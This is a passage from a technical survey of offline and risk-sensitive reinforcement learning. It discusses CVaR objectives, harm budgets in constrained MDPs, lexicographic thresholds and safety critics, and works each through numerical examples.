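In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) create a milder mismatch by training a chain of up to four actors. The first stays near the recorded actions and supplies the actions for the critic's targets. Each later actor seeks higher values while staying near the one before it, and the deployed agent follows the last. The critic therefore evaluates a more cautious policy than the one the agent follows.

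Over a middle range of settings for the total size of the improvement, the four-actor chain averaged 79.9 on locomotion, compared with 41.9 for a single actor. Most of this gap isn't due to the mismatch, because the first actor in the chain makes only a quarter of the improvement that the single actor attempts. In a fairer comparison, between the chain's last and first actors, which share a critic, the last scored 9.1 points higher on average. At larger settings that advantage disappeared (−0.2 points on average).

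Other researchers try to remove the mismatch. Many agents generate several actions at deployment and take the one with the highest estimated value, which takes extra computation. In *Behavior-Flow Q-Gradient Transport*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) train a policy that samples a single action each time, whether to collect data, compute the backup target or act at deployment. On 30 OGBench tasks, it beat earlier policies that generate an action in one pass, and on hard tasks it was comparable to strong, slower policies.

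A new method often changes both the values and the acting rule, so it can be hard to tell which change helped. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) addresses this by training critics with three different backups and applying the same four ways of choosing actions to each.

### When another policy is the safer one to evaluate

Suppose the records contain three routes. Route C leads to a state where an unrecorded action looks excellent but is harmful.

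| Route | What π₀ collects afterwards | What the agent would collect | Estimate for the agent's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 1 | −5 | 12 |

An agent that uses the values of π₀ takes route A and collects 7, 1 less than the best it could do. An agent that evaluates its own policy takes route C and collects −5, so the mismatch here causes a small loss but prevents a larger one.

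It also gives the designer a minimum expected return. By the performance difference formula, an agent that improves on π₀ using accurate values earns at least as much as π₀. To get the same assurance about the agent's own policy, the designer would need accurate values for actions that may not be in the data.

This favours evaluating π₀ when it was already fairly good and tried few alternatives. If π₀ was poor but tried almost everything, its values are a bad guide to what a better agent could earn, while the data are good enough to evaluate other policies. Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed random data with data from a moderately good policy to find where one method starts to outperform the other. The one-step method did better once the mix included a surprisingly small amount of the better data.

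The minimum no longer holds if the agent can't do what π₀ did. Suppose the delivery robot learns from skilled operators who always walked straight along the ledge. Their records correctly give the ledge a value of 10, but a robot that steps aside one time in five earns only 6 there. Because no fall appears in the data, the robot's value estimates give it no reason to take the detour. The agent's early choices can also lead to states that π₀ never visited. Kumar and colleagues point out that this can happen at deployment even though the backup uses only recorded states.

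## Can an agent be made risk-averse only by changing how it picks actions?

An offline agent may act cautiously because its value estimates could be wrong, but an agent can also be designed to avoid the worst outcomes when the probability of each outcome is known exactly. An ordinary value doesn't help with this, because it is an average and doesn't show how bad the worst returns are. One natural approach is to train the agent to estimate the full range of possible returns, then change only its acting rule so that it picks actions whose bad outcomes are mild.

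### Measuring the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose a gamble wins 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1, for an average of 89. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes are all losses, so the CVaR is −10. At α = 0.2, half of the worst fifth are losses and half are wins, so it is 45. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average. An equivalent formula for a return Z is

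CVaR_α(Z) = max_c { c − E[(c − Z)⁺]/α },

where (c − Z)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which Z falls below a cutoff c, or zero if it doesn't. The best cutoff is the return that separates the worst fraction α from the rest.

The measure becomes ambiguous when the agent acts more than once. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-step example with no discounting and α = 0.1. At each step, the agent either takes this gamble or pays 5. An agent that gambles twice ends with 200 on 81% of trips, 90 on 18% and −20 on 1%. The worst tenth contains all of the −20s and half of the 90s, so the CVaR is (0.01 × (−20) + 0.09 × 90)/0.1 = 79. (The paper's table mistakenly has 7.9.) No other policy has a higher CVaR.

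That figure is the static CVaR, which applies once to the return of the whole task. Dynamic CVaR applies at every step, starting from the last:

D(s, a) = CVaR_α[r + γ max_b D(s′, b)].

At the last step, the gamble is worth −10 and paying is worth −5, so the agent pays. One step earlier, the gamble is worth −10 − 5 = −15 and paying is worth −10, so it pays again. The best policy under the dynamic measure always loses 10, while the best policy under the static measure averages 178.

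### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the distribution of returns for each action instead of only the average. To back up a distribution, the agent takes the distribution stored for the next state and action, multiplies every return in it by γ and adds the reward. A common version stores 100 quantiles per action, so the CVaR at level 0.25 is the average of the lowest 25 quantiles. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Bellemare and colleagues showed in 2017 that this backup is a contraction for a fixed policy, so the distributions converge.

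Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, used return distributions to choose actions by CVaR and similar measures in Atari games. In each state, the agent takes the action whose future return has the best CVaR. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, note that many online and offline methods have adopted this approach because it is simple.

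The stored distributions still depend on the policy assumed for later steps. If the designer changes only the acting rule, the backup still calculates returns as if the agent will later take the action with the highest average return. The designer can instead use CVaR to choose the next action in the backup too, which is the version usually studied. The results for the two-step example are below.

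| Agent | First step | Second step | CVaR it expects | CVaR it gets | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid (backup assumes the highest average) | gamble | pay | 79 | −15 | 84 |
| Matched (backup assumes the highest CVaR) | pay | pay | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Best static policy | gamble | gamble | 79 | 79 | 178 |

The hybrid is a naive planner. It gambles at first because it expects to gamble again, but then it pays instead. Changing only the acting rule therefore gives it the worst CVaR of the three. The matched agent is a sophisticated planner, but its CVaR is still 89 points worse than that of the best static policy.

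In this example, the matched backup converges after two rounds, but to a poor policy. Zhou and colleagues describe it as failing to converge here, though they are right that the backup is not a contraction in general when it chooses actions by CVaR.

### A recipe that can miss both objectives

The matched agent in the table finds the best policy for dynamic CVaR, but Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove that it doesn't always do so and can also miss the static optimum. They state their counterexamples in symbols, but a fair coin, a prize of 100, a sure payment of 1 and α = 0.4 meet their conditions. A single toss that pays 100 for heads and nothing for tails has a CVaR of 0, because the worst 40% of outcomes are all tails.

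In the first problem, the agent can take a certain payoff of 1 or play a game. Heads on the first toss wins 100, and tails leads to a second toss for the same prize. The game pays 0 a quarter of the time and 100 otherwise, so its CVaR over the worst 40% of outcomes is (0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 100)/0.4 = 37.5. An agent following the recipe therefore plays the game. Dynamic CVaR replaces the second toss with that toss's own CVaR, which is 0. This reduces the game to a single toss for 100 or 0, whose CVaR is also 0, so the dynamic optimum is to take the 1.

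In the second problem, the agent has to make the first toss, which pays 0 or 100. It then chooses between another such toss and a sure 1. An agent following the recipe compares the toss's CVaR of 0 with the sure 1 and takes the 1. Its total is 1 or 101, with a CVaR of 1. An agent that always takes the second toss gets 0, 100 or 200 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Its CVaR is 37.5, which is the static optimum.

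The recipe goes wrong because it evaluates the whole remaining return, as static CVaR does, but assumes later choices that ignore what the agent has already received. This doesn't matter for averages, because the average of a mixture of outcomes is the mixture of their averages, so an agent that raises the average in each state also raises it for the whole task. CVaR lacks this property. A toss for 100 and a sure 0 have the same CVaR, but in the first problem, choosing the sure 0 instead of the toss after tails would lower the CVaR of the game from 37.5 to 0.

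In both problems, the best policy depends only on the current state, so the recipe fails even when the agent doesn't need to remember the past.

### Tracking the reward so far

In general, though, the static optimum does depend on the past. If an agent has just lost 10 in the two-step gamble and considers only what comes next, it should pay 5. But trips that start with a loss are a tenth of all trips and make up the entire worst tenth, so the static optimum is to maximize their average return by gambling again.

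Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, turn the static problem into an ordinary one by adding a number to the state. (Average value at risk is another name for CVaR.) The CVaR formula already contains a maximum over cutoffs, so the designer can fix a cutoff first and then look for the best policy:

max_π CVaR_α = max_c { c − (1/α) min_π E[(c − Z)⁺] }.

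For a given cutoff, the agent has to minimise the expected amount by which its return falls short. The only information it needs about the past is how much of the cutoff remains, which changes from c to (c − r)/γ after a reward r. A remaining aspiration is updated in the same way, and a limit on total harm requires the agent to track a similar quantity, the remaining harm budget.

With a cutoff of 90, an agent that loses the first gamble still needs 100. Gambling again leaves an average shortfall of 0.1 × 110 = 11, while paying leaves a shortfall of 105, so it gambles. If it wins the first gamble, the remaining cutoff is −10, and it can't fall short whatever it does next. The expected shortfall at the start is therefore 0.1 × 11 = 1.1, and the formula gives 90 − 1.1/0.1 = 79, the static optimum.

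An agent that keeps track of the cutoff is matched and plan-consistent, and its value estimates are accurate. If it dropped the cutoff and optimised for the worst tenth of its possible remaining returns in each new state, it would be a naive planner again.

Some of the resulting behaviour may not be what a designer wants from a safe agent. After enough losses, the agent can no longer reach the cutoff. Minimising the shortfall is then the same as maximising the average return, so the agent stops being risk-averse. After a good start, it doesn't care how far above the cutoff it finishes. Lim and Malik say that an agent can take more risk once it has collected a lot, while Moghimi and Ku say that it becomes more cautious. Both can be true, because an agent with a remaining cutoff of −10 accepts any gamble that can't lose more than 10, but larger losses count against it.

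### One distribution for every cutoff

Learning a separate value for each state, action and cutoff can take a lot of experience. Lim and Malik's agent stores only one return distribution for each state and action, and uses the cutoff to choose between actions. It first takes the action with the best CVaR and sets the cutoff to the α-quantile of that action's returns. After each reward, it updates the cutoff and takes the action with the smallest expected shortfall below it. The backup picks the next action the same way, using a cutoff saved with each recorded step.

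A single distribution can't be accurate for two cutoffs that call for different later actions. Lim and Malik therefore assume that the optimal policy is unique and depends only on the current state. They prove that, under a further condition on the cutoffs, this policy's return distributions are a fixed point of the new backup. Whether learning reaches that fixed point from other starting estimates is an open question.

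The first experiment has three steps and a discount factor of 0.9. At each step the agent chooses between a reward that averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and one that averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Over the whole task, the riskier reward is the better choice at every step if the CVaR level α is above about 0.63. For the last step alone, the threshold rises to about 0.83, because a single step lacks the partial canceling of good and bad luck that happens over several steps. When α is between these two thresholds, the usual method is too cautious at the last step. The new method got a higher CVaR at every level tested.

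They also trained agents to decide when to exercise stock options on ten large US companies, using simulated prices fitted to data from 2005 to 2015. On real prices from 2016 to 2019, the new method did better than the recipe, most clearly at low values of α. In the Atari game Asterix, with α = 0.25, the recipe did worse than an ordinary risk-neutral agent on both average return and CVaR. The new method had the best CVaR, but this comparison used only three training runs per method.

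### Giving the agent a signal before the end

Bäuerle and Ott's version gives the agent no reward until the task ends, when it receives minus the shortfall. In a task that never ends, it never receives anything. If V(s, c) is minus the expected shortfall, the backup is

V(s, c) = max_a γ E[V(s′, (c − r)/γ)].

This backup has no separate reward term, so estimates that start at zero stay there. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that zero is the backup's only bounded fixed point. The correct values are unbounded because the shortfall grows without limit as the cutoff rises. Repeated backups are guaranteed to reach these values only if the starting estimates have a particular shape, and it is unclear how to keep a neural network's estimates in that shape.

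Muni and colleagues instead reward the agent at each step for reducing the shortfall:

r̃ = c⁺ − (c − r)⁺,

where c⁺ is c if c is positive and zero otherwise. With a cutoff of 90, losing 10 gives a reward of −10, and winning 100 gives 90, because the last 10 points are above the cutoff. If the agent loses and then wins, it gets −10 and then 100, again 90 in total. The discounted sum always equals the starting c⁺ minus the final shortfall, so the best policy for a given cutoff is unchanged. But the values are now bounded, and the backup is a contraction on all bounded value functions, so learning can start from any bounded estimates.

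The cutoff can be any number, so the program rounds it to a grid with spacing Δ, which causes an error in the CVaR of at most γΔ/[α(1 − γ)]. The experiments used γ = 0.9 and a spacing of about 0.04, so the bound is about 0.4 at α = 1 but about 40 at α = 0.01. The latter is too loose to be very useful when returns lie between −100 and 0, though measured errors did shrink as the grid became finer.

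This method also needs less experience than you might expect from its larger state. After each observed step, the program can calculate what the next cutoff would have been from any starting cutoff, so it can use that one step to update the estimates for every cutoff.

Muni and colleagues tested the method on a 4 × 5 grid where each step gives a reward of −1, or −10 in a crater, and a quarter of the robot's moves go in an unintended direction. A single training run covers every risk level, because the designer can choose the starting cutoff afterwards. As α fell, the robot entered craters less often, switching to a longer and safer route at an α of about 0.5 to 0.6. At low α, its CVaR was higher than a risk-neutral robot's. Q-learning's results closely matched those calculated from a known model, except near the α where the robot switched routes. All of these tests stored values in tables,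 so it is still unclear how well the method works with neural networks.

### An augmentation that proved wrong

For several years, a different augmentation looked more practical. The agent tracks a risk level between 0 and 1 instead of a cutoff, which is easier to divide into a grid. Chow and colleagues introduced this method in 2015, and several later papers built on it. It relies on a true fact about a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the risk level:

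CVaR_α = min_ζ Σ_s ζ_s CVaR_{α_s}, with α_s = αζ_s/p_s.

Here p_s is the probability of reaching state s, and ζ_s is the share of the worst outcomes that come from s. The minimum runs over all ways of dividing those outcomes among the states, provided every α_s stays at or below 1. To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues put a separate maximum over actions inside the sum for each state and risk level.

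*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that this last step is invalid. In its counterexample, α is 0.5 and the agent is equally likely to start in either of two states. In the first state it can take 0 or a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. In the second it always gets 10. Taking the 0 gives a CVaR of 0, and the gamble gives (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

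The 4 comes from assuming that the agent can choose its action after learning how the worst outcomes divide between the two states. If ζ₁ is the first state's share, taking the 0 is worth 10 − 10ζ₁, and the gamble is worth the larger of 10 − 60ζ₁ and 90ζ₁ − 50. An agent that could switch to the gamble when ζ₁ rises above 0.6 would never do worse than 4. But ζ₁ exists only in the calculation, so the agent has to pick the same action whatever its value. The backup combines choices that no single policy can make, as in Lu and colleagues' delusional bias, and using a finer grid doesn't fix this.

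Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove that the decomposition can overestimate, but never underestimate, the value of a policy that does use the tracked risk level, and that this overestimation explains the bad policies the method returned. They also construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting risk level, and recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. The result doesn't affect Muni and colleagues' single training run, because their agent tracks a cutoff. Hau and colleagues also confirm that methods that track accumulated reward remain correct.

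### What dynamic risk gains and loses

A designer can avoid augmentation by choosing dynamic CVaR as the objective. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruszczyński, 2009) derived backups for a broad class of dynamic risk measures and proved that policy iteration converges. For dynamic CVaR, the backup is a contraction, and some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The agent is also plan-consistent without needing memory. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that reapply a static one at each step.

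Dynamic CVaR is hard to interpret, however. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with an independent 10% chance of losing 10, and α is 0.1. Dynamic CVaR is −100, which is the return when the agent loses at every step. That happens once in ten billion runs. Static CVaR is about −28. An agent with the dynamic objective would accept a certain loss of up to 100 to avoid this task.

Dynamic CVaR can also be too optimistic. Suppose α is 0.6 and the agent wins 100 only if two fair coins both land heads. It wins nothing 75% of the time, so the game's static CVaR is 0. Under dynamic CVaR, the second toss is worth (0.1 × 100)/0.6 ≈ 16.7 if the first coin lands heads, and the whole game is worth about 2.8, so the agent would turn down a guaranteed 1 to play. The dynamic value is therefore not a lower limit on the average of the worst outcomes, even if the agent optimises it perfectly.

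A designer who cares about the total over a task, such as money lost or damage done, has reason to prefer the static measure even though it requires a larger state. One alternative to CVaR, from Moghimi and Ku's *Beyond CVaR* (2025), combines CVaRs at several levels so that good outcomes also count. Their agent tracks the reward so far and the current discount, and alternates between improving its policy and updating how much each return counts. They prove that the objective never falls from one round to the next, but not that it reaches the best possible value.

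## Why do limits on total harm break step-by-step planning?

A limit on total harm applies to the whole task, just as static CVaR depends on the whole task's return. For example, a designer might want a robot to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its chance of injuring someone below one in a thousand per trip. An ordinary backup then lacks the information needed to decide whether a risky action is acceptable in one state, because that depends on how much risk the agent takes in other states, including ones it doesn't reach on this trip.

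### A reward and a limit

The usual formal setting is a constrained Markov decision process. Each step has a cost c, which measures harm, as well as a reward r, and the designer sets a limit d on the expected total cost:

maximise E_π[r₁ + γr₂ + …] subject to E_π[c₁ + γc₂ + …] ≤ d.

The examples below use no discounting. Harm can happen at most once and has a cost of 1, so the expected total cost is the probability of harm.

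The Lagrangian method turns this into an ordinary problem by subtracting harm c, weighted by λ, from the reward r. The agent maximises r − λc with a max backup. The program raises λ when total harm is above the limit and lowers it when it is below.

Suppose an agent can take a risky action, which pays 10 and has a 0.2 chance of causing harm, or a safe action, which pays 0. If the chance of harm is limited to 0.1, the best policy takes the risky action half the time and earns 5 on average. But the combined value of the risky action is 10 − 0.2λ, so a greedy agent always takes it if λ is below 50 and never takes it if λ is above 50. At 50 the two actions tie, and the values don't determine how often to take each one. During training, λ moves up and down around 50 and the agent switches between always and never taking the risky action. If the designer stops training and deploys the agent, it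 will either always take the risky action or never take it.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three places. From the base, an agent can go to either of two regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. It can do this by choosing between its two actions with equal probability everywhere. This policy is optimal only when the constraints are weighted so that every place has the same combined reward, but with those weights a policy that never leaves the first region is also optimal.

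Their solution is to make the weight on each requirement part of the state and keep updating these weights after deployment. If the agent has neglected the second region, the reward for being there rises until the agent goes. They prove that the agent meets its requirements in the long run with probability 1, and that its reward is close to the best possible if the updates are small. The updates can't stop, though, because the policy for any single set of weights may be bad.

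### Applying the same limit twice

Now suppose the agent first moves to either X or another state, Y, with equal probability. No action at Y gives a reward or causes harm. With a limit of 0.1 set at the start, the agent can take the risky action every time it reaches X, because this causes harm on 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of all trips. Its expected return is then 5.

Once the agent is at X, however, the risky action has a 0.2 chance of causing harm. An agent that applies the limit of 0.1 again there takes the risky action only half the time. It earns 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 on average, half of what its plan assumed, and its overall chance of causing harm is 0.05, half of what the designer allowed. If offered a safe reward of 4 at the start, this naive planner would have turned it down for a plan it valued at 5.

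Applying the limit again partway through a trip can also make an agent do too much harm. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) restates Haviv's original example of this from 1996. Half the time, a system enters a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it can choose between earning $10 and earning $20 per step, and the $20 option puts it in bad states 10% of the time. Time in bad states is limited to 12.5%, averaged over all trips. Choosing the $20 would give an average of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, so the plan has to choose the $10. But an agent that applies the limit again when it reaches the choice will take the $20, because 10% is below 12.5%, and so exceed the limit over all trips.

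Haviv objected that the best plan at the start is no longer best later. Chong and colleagues show that it remains best if the agent adjusts the limit for what happens on other trips. In Haviv's example, the limit at the choice becomes 5%, because 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%. In the example with X and Y, it rises to 0.2 at X. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) makes the general point that a plan's consistency depends on which later problems it has to solve. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) derives a consistent policy for Haviv's example from the risk still to come.

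The adjusted limit can allow reckless behaviour in rare situations, which a designer may not want. Chong and colleagues imagine someone who might win a lottery and wants to be broke at most 30% of the time on average. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the best plan is to squander the winnings, since this hardly affects the average. Similarly, if the agent reached X on only 1% of trips, a limit of 0.1 at the start would permit an action at X that was certain to cause harm.

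Haviv suggested a limit that has to hold on every trip, but no policy can satisfy it in Haviv's example, because the agent has a 20% chance of ending up in the region whatever it does. Chong and colleagues propose limiting only the harm that depends on the agent's decisions, which would allow the $20 option.

A limit on average harm may be enough if harm means a broken part in a large fleet of robots. But if it means injury to a person standing at X, that person's 0.2 chance of injury may matter more, and the designer could have good reason to apply the limit again at X. The backup should then assume that the agent will apply it there. An agent whose backup matches its acting rule in this way would value the start at 2.5 and take the safe option worth 4.

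### Carrying the remaining budget

To enforce a limit on the average, the designer can add the remaining harm budget b to the state. Without discounting, the backup becomes

Ordinary step-by-step planning chooses the best action using only the current state s. Under a limit on expected total harm, the best action can also depend on b, the expected harm still allowed, so the planner needs a value for each combination of state and budget: V(s, b) = max { r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ ∣ s, a) V(s′, b_s′) }, subject to c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ ∣ s, a) b_s′ ≤ b. Here r(s, a) and c(s, a) are the immediate reward and harm from action a, and P(s′ ∣ s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′. The planner chooses both the action and a harm budget b_s′ for each possible next state. These budgets share one limit, so the planner can't set each of them independently.

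The agent chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and divides the rest of the budget among the possible next states. Aspiration rescaling similarly gives each next state a different aspiration. At X, every 0.1 of budget is worth 5, up to a maximum of 10, while at Y budget is worth nothing. An agent that starts with 0.1 therefore assigns 0.2 to X and 0 to Y. When it reaches X, it has enough budget to take the risky action every time, as it planned.

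In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019), Carrara, Laroche and colleagues show that the solution to a problem with an adjustable budget is a fixed point of a backup of this kind. Earlier methods needed a known model and a finite number of states, but theirs learns from experience using neural networks. They tested it on simulated spoken dialogue and driving.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, also put the safety limit into the state, but they want it to hold with probability 1 instead of on average. Their agent deducts actual harm from its budget, and they change the reward so that exhausting the budget is never worthwhile. An ordinary backup then works again, so the designer can use any standard learning algorithm. One policy can also serve for several limits.

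This stricter limit changes the answer in the example. A single incident counts as 1 unit of harm, which would exceed a budget of 0.1, so the agent has to refuse the risky action and earn 0. A limit that must hold with probability 1 makes more sense for harm that builds up in small, predictable amounts, such as wear on a motor.

The agent needs more experience to learn with the larger state, and it may also need to measure harm after deployment. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an agent that tracks its reward so far needs a reward signal even after it has finished learning. Designers often train robots with thermal cameras, motion capture and other equipment that won't be available after deployment.

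In Vamplew and Foale's example, an agent has two objectives and tries to maximize the lower of its two totals. One option gives 4 towards an objective picked at random, then lets the agent choose which objective receives another 4. If the agent can see the first reward, it always finishes with 4 on each. The other option gives 3 on each. An agent trained with visible rewards values the first option at 4. Suppose that after deployment it can't see the rewards and relies on a learned reward model, which estimates the first reward as its average, 2 on each objective. The agent then chooses the wrong objective half the time and its lower total averages 2, so it should have taken the certain 3. Its backup assumed a later policy that needed information the deployed agent doesn't have. Vamplew and Foale recommend training with the learned reward model if the agent will have to rely on it later.

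### Meeting thresholds in order of priority

A designer can also give an agent several objectives and set a threshold for the most important one. Under thresholded lexicographic ordering, the agent first compares actions on the most important objective, ignoring any amount above the threshold. Among actions that tie, it picks the one that does best on the next objective. The agent therefore has a separate value estimate for each action on each objective.

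The threshold applies to the whole task, so the agent has to count what it has already used. *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2021) demonstrates this with a submarine that has 16 steps to find treasure. The best treasure within the limit is worth 50 and takes 14 steps. An agent that ignores the time already spent reaches the point directly above this treasure after 13 steps, then heads for one worth 124 that is six steps away. It learns from the backup that this route takes too long, so it settles for a much smaller treasure near the start. Adding the reward so far to the state fixes the problem because nothing in this environment is random.

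It doesn't fix their second example, in which a trader flies from planet A to planet B and back. The trader wants to minimise the average time, but must complete at least 88% of missions. A failed flight ends the mission.

| Route | Success, A to B | Average time, A to B | Success, B to A | Average time, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
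| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The best policy that always makes the same choices flies direct to B and returns by the indirect route. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 on average. The agent usually learns the reverse, indirect and then direct, which also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9.

The mistake begins at B. The success reward comes only at the end, so the agent has earned none by then, whichever route it took. The direct route home has a 90% chance of success, above the 88% threshold, and is faster than the indirect one, so the agent always plans to fly home direct. Given that plan, only the indirect route from A keeps the overall success rate above the threshold.

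A budget would prevent this. After a direct flight to B, the return has to succeed with probability at least 0.88/0.9 ≈ 98%, so the agent has to take the indirect route home. The agent can't work this out from its reward so far, because the 10% of missions that fail on the direct flight are other trips. If the agent could randomise, it could do better by teleporting to B on 80% of trips, flying there indirectly on the rest, and always returning by the indirect route, which would succeed exactly 88% of the time and take 11.2 on average.

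In Vamplew and colleagues' experiment, 12 of 20 training runs ended with the indirect-then-direct policy, and only one ended with the better direct-then-indirect policy. Random errors caused some of the other results, because a small error can move an estimate across the threshold. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues repeated the experiment in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024), reducing the step size to zero during training so that the estimates settled. All 20 runs then learned the wrong policy. They also tried three repairs, again with a shrinking step size.

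| Repair | Runs that found the best policy | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Give −1 on the success objective for a failed mission | 20 of 20 | Failed in a version where the danger comes one step later |
| Estimate the average return on trips that don't reach the current state | 20 of 20 | Found the same policy in 20 of 20 runs after a change in travel times made it the wrong one |
| Choose a complete policy at the start and keep to it | 20 of 20 | The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states |

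The last repair, a committed planner, works for the trader, who has only nine policies to compare. In the test of the first repair with a delayed danger, which used a constant step size, none of the 20 runs found the best policy. Ding and colleagues suggest methods that adjust a whole policy directly instead of choosing actions state by state, although many of these methods produce policies that act at random.

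### Whose failure does a safety critic estimate?

Many agents have a safety critic, which is a separate value estimate for the chance of a later failure, such as a fall or a collision. Its target is 1 in a failed state and γQ_fail(s′, a′) otherwise, where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The agent rejects any action whose estimate is above a threshold. Rejecting actions changes the agent's policy, so the designer has to decide which policy should supply a′.

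Suppose a robot is about to enter a narrow aisle. If it followed its task policy, which only pursues reward, with nothing to correct it, it would hit something on 30% of trips. If a safety mechanism took over near obstacles, the rate would be 4%. If the robot entered and then immediately backed out, the rate would be 0.1%.

| Policy the critic assumes after entry | Estimated risk | With a 5% limit | With a 1% limit |
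|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 30% | refuses | refuses |
| Corrected policy | 4% | enters | refuses |
| Safest possible policy | 0.1% | enters | enters |

The robot follows the corrected policy. If its critic evaluates the task policy instead, the robot stays out of an aisle that meets the 5% limit. If the critic evaluates the safest possible policy, the robot enters the aisle even though the aisle exceeds the 1% limit.

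In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train the critic to estimate risk under the corrected policy. Their method, SQRL, removes actions that the critic rates too risky and samples from the rest. If no sampled action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. Because the critic's target uses the recorded next action, as Sarsa's does, they train it on a small set of recent episodes from the corrected policy. They warn that training on all past experience would make the critic too pessimistic, since a careful action early in training may have been followed by reckless ones.

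The assumed policy now depends on the critic's estimates, which can make learning unstable. Suppose a state has two equally likely actions with estimated risks of 1% and 4.9%, and the threshold is 5%. The state's estimated risk is about 3%. If the second estimate rises to 5.1%, the agent drops that action and the state's estimated risk falls to 1%. A jump of this kind left Langlois and Everitt's override example without a solution. SQRL's safety proof assumes that the critic is already exact, so it doesn't address this instability. The critic also stays fixed while the agent learns a new task, so it still estimates risk under the corrected policy from the old task.

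The results in simulation were good, however. A four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it. In a navigation task with lava pits, the robot fell into a pit only 1% of the time. A robot hand turning a cube dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method, but the agent without a critic performed the task better.

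*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) also evaluates the corrected policy, but makes the correction with a second policy, which is trained to minimise the critic's estimate and takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action that is too risky. The critic's target draws the next action from the combination of the two policies, so the critic can learn from older data without assuming that the agent will repeat old mistakes.

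Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times in an obstacle-avoidance test on a real robot arm. The simulated comparison included SQRL. But the methods that used a critic all started from the same pretrained one, so these results mainly show the benefit of a separate recovery policy, not of estimating one policy's failures instead of another's. Leaving out the pretraining hurt performance much more than leaving out later updates to the critic and recovery policy. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, which suggests that the critic often detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation.

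More recent designs make the recovery policy easier to predict. *SEVI* (2026) trains it in advance on human-guided recoveries (200 for a real robot that plugs in a USB connector) and uses the same recovery policy in every version it compares. *SafeExplorer* (2026) deals with a related error in the estimates of task reward. If the environment and the recovery policy are deterministic, it calculates exactly what happens during a recovery. On a simulated two-legged runner, the version that learned this value instead of calculating it did worse than every other variant.

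### Relying on the safest possible policy

Reachability-based critics usually ask whether any policy could avoid failure from here. They use a function h(s) that is positive when the state breaks a constraint, for example by how far a robot has gone into an obstacle. The value of an action is the highest h that will occur if the agent then does everything it can to keep h low:

Q_h(s, a) = max { h(s), min_b Q_h(s′, b) }.

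*Safe Score Matching* (2026) defines this value alongside a version for a given policy, in which that policy picks the next action instead of the minimum. The version with the minimum assumes the safest possible policy, which the agent mostly doesn't follow. The agent can still stay safe if each action always has the same outcome and the values are exact, because an action with a value of zero or less leads to a state where at least one action also has a value of zero or less. The agent can therefore choose any such action to pursue its task and will always have another one at the next step. This works only if the agent can find and execute the safe action, which a weak recovery policy might fail to do.

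For that reason, some methods evaluate a policy the agent actually has. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates the worst violation under the current policy and uses a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state, instead of one for total harm. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) trains a dedicated safety policy and estimates the worst violation under it.

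*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) tested how well several learning rules identified the safe states of a simple moving object. SQRL's rule identified most of them, but its accuracy depended heavily on the chosen threshold, whereas a reachability value has a natural threshold at zero.

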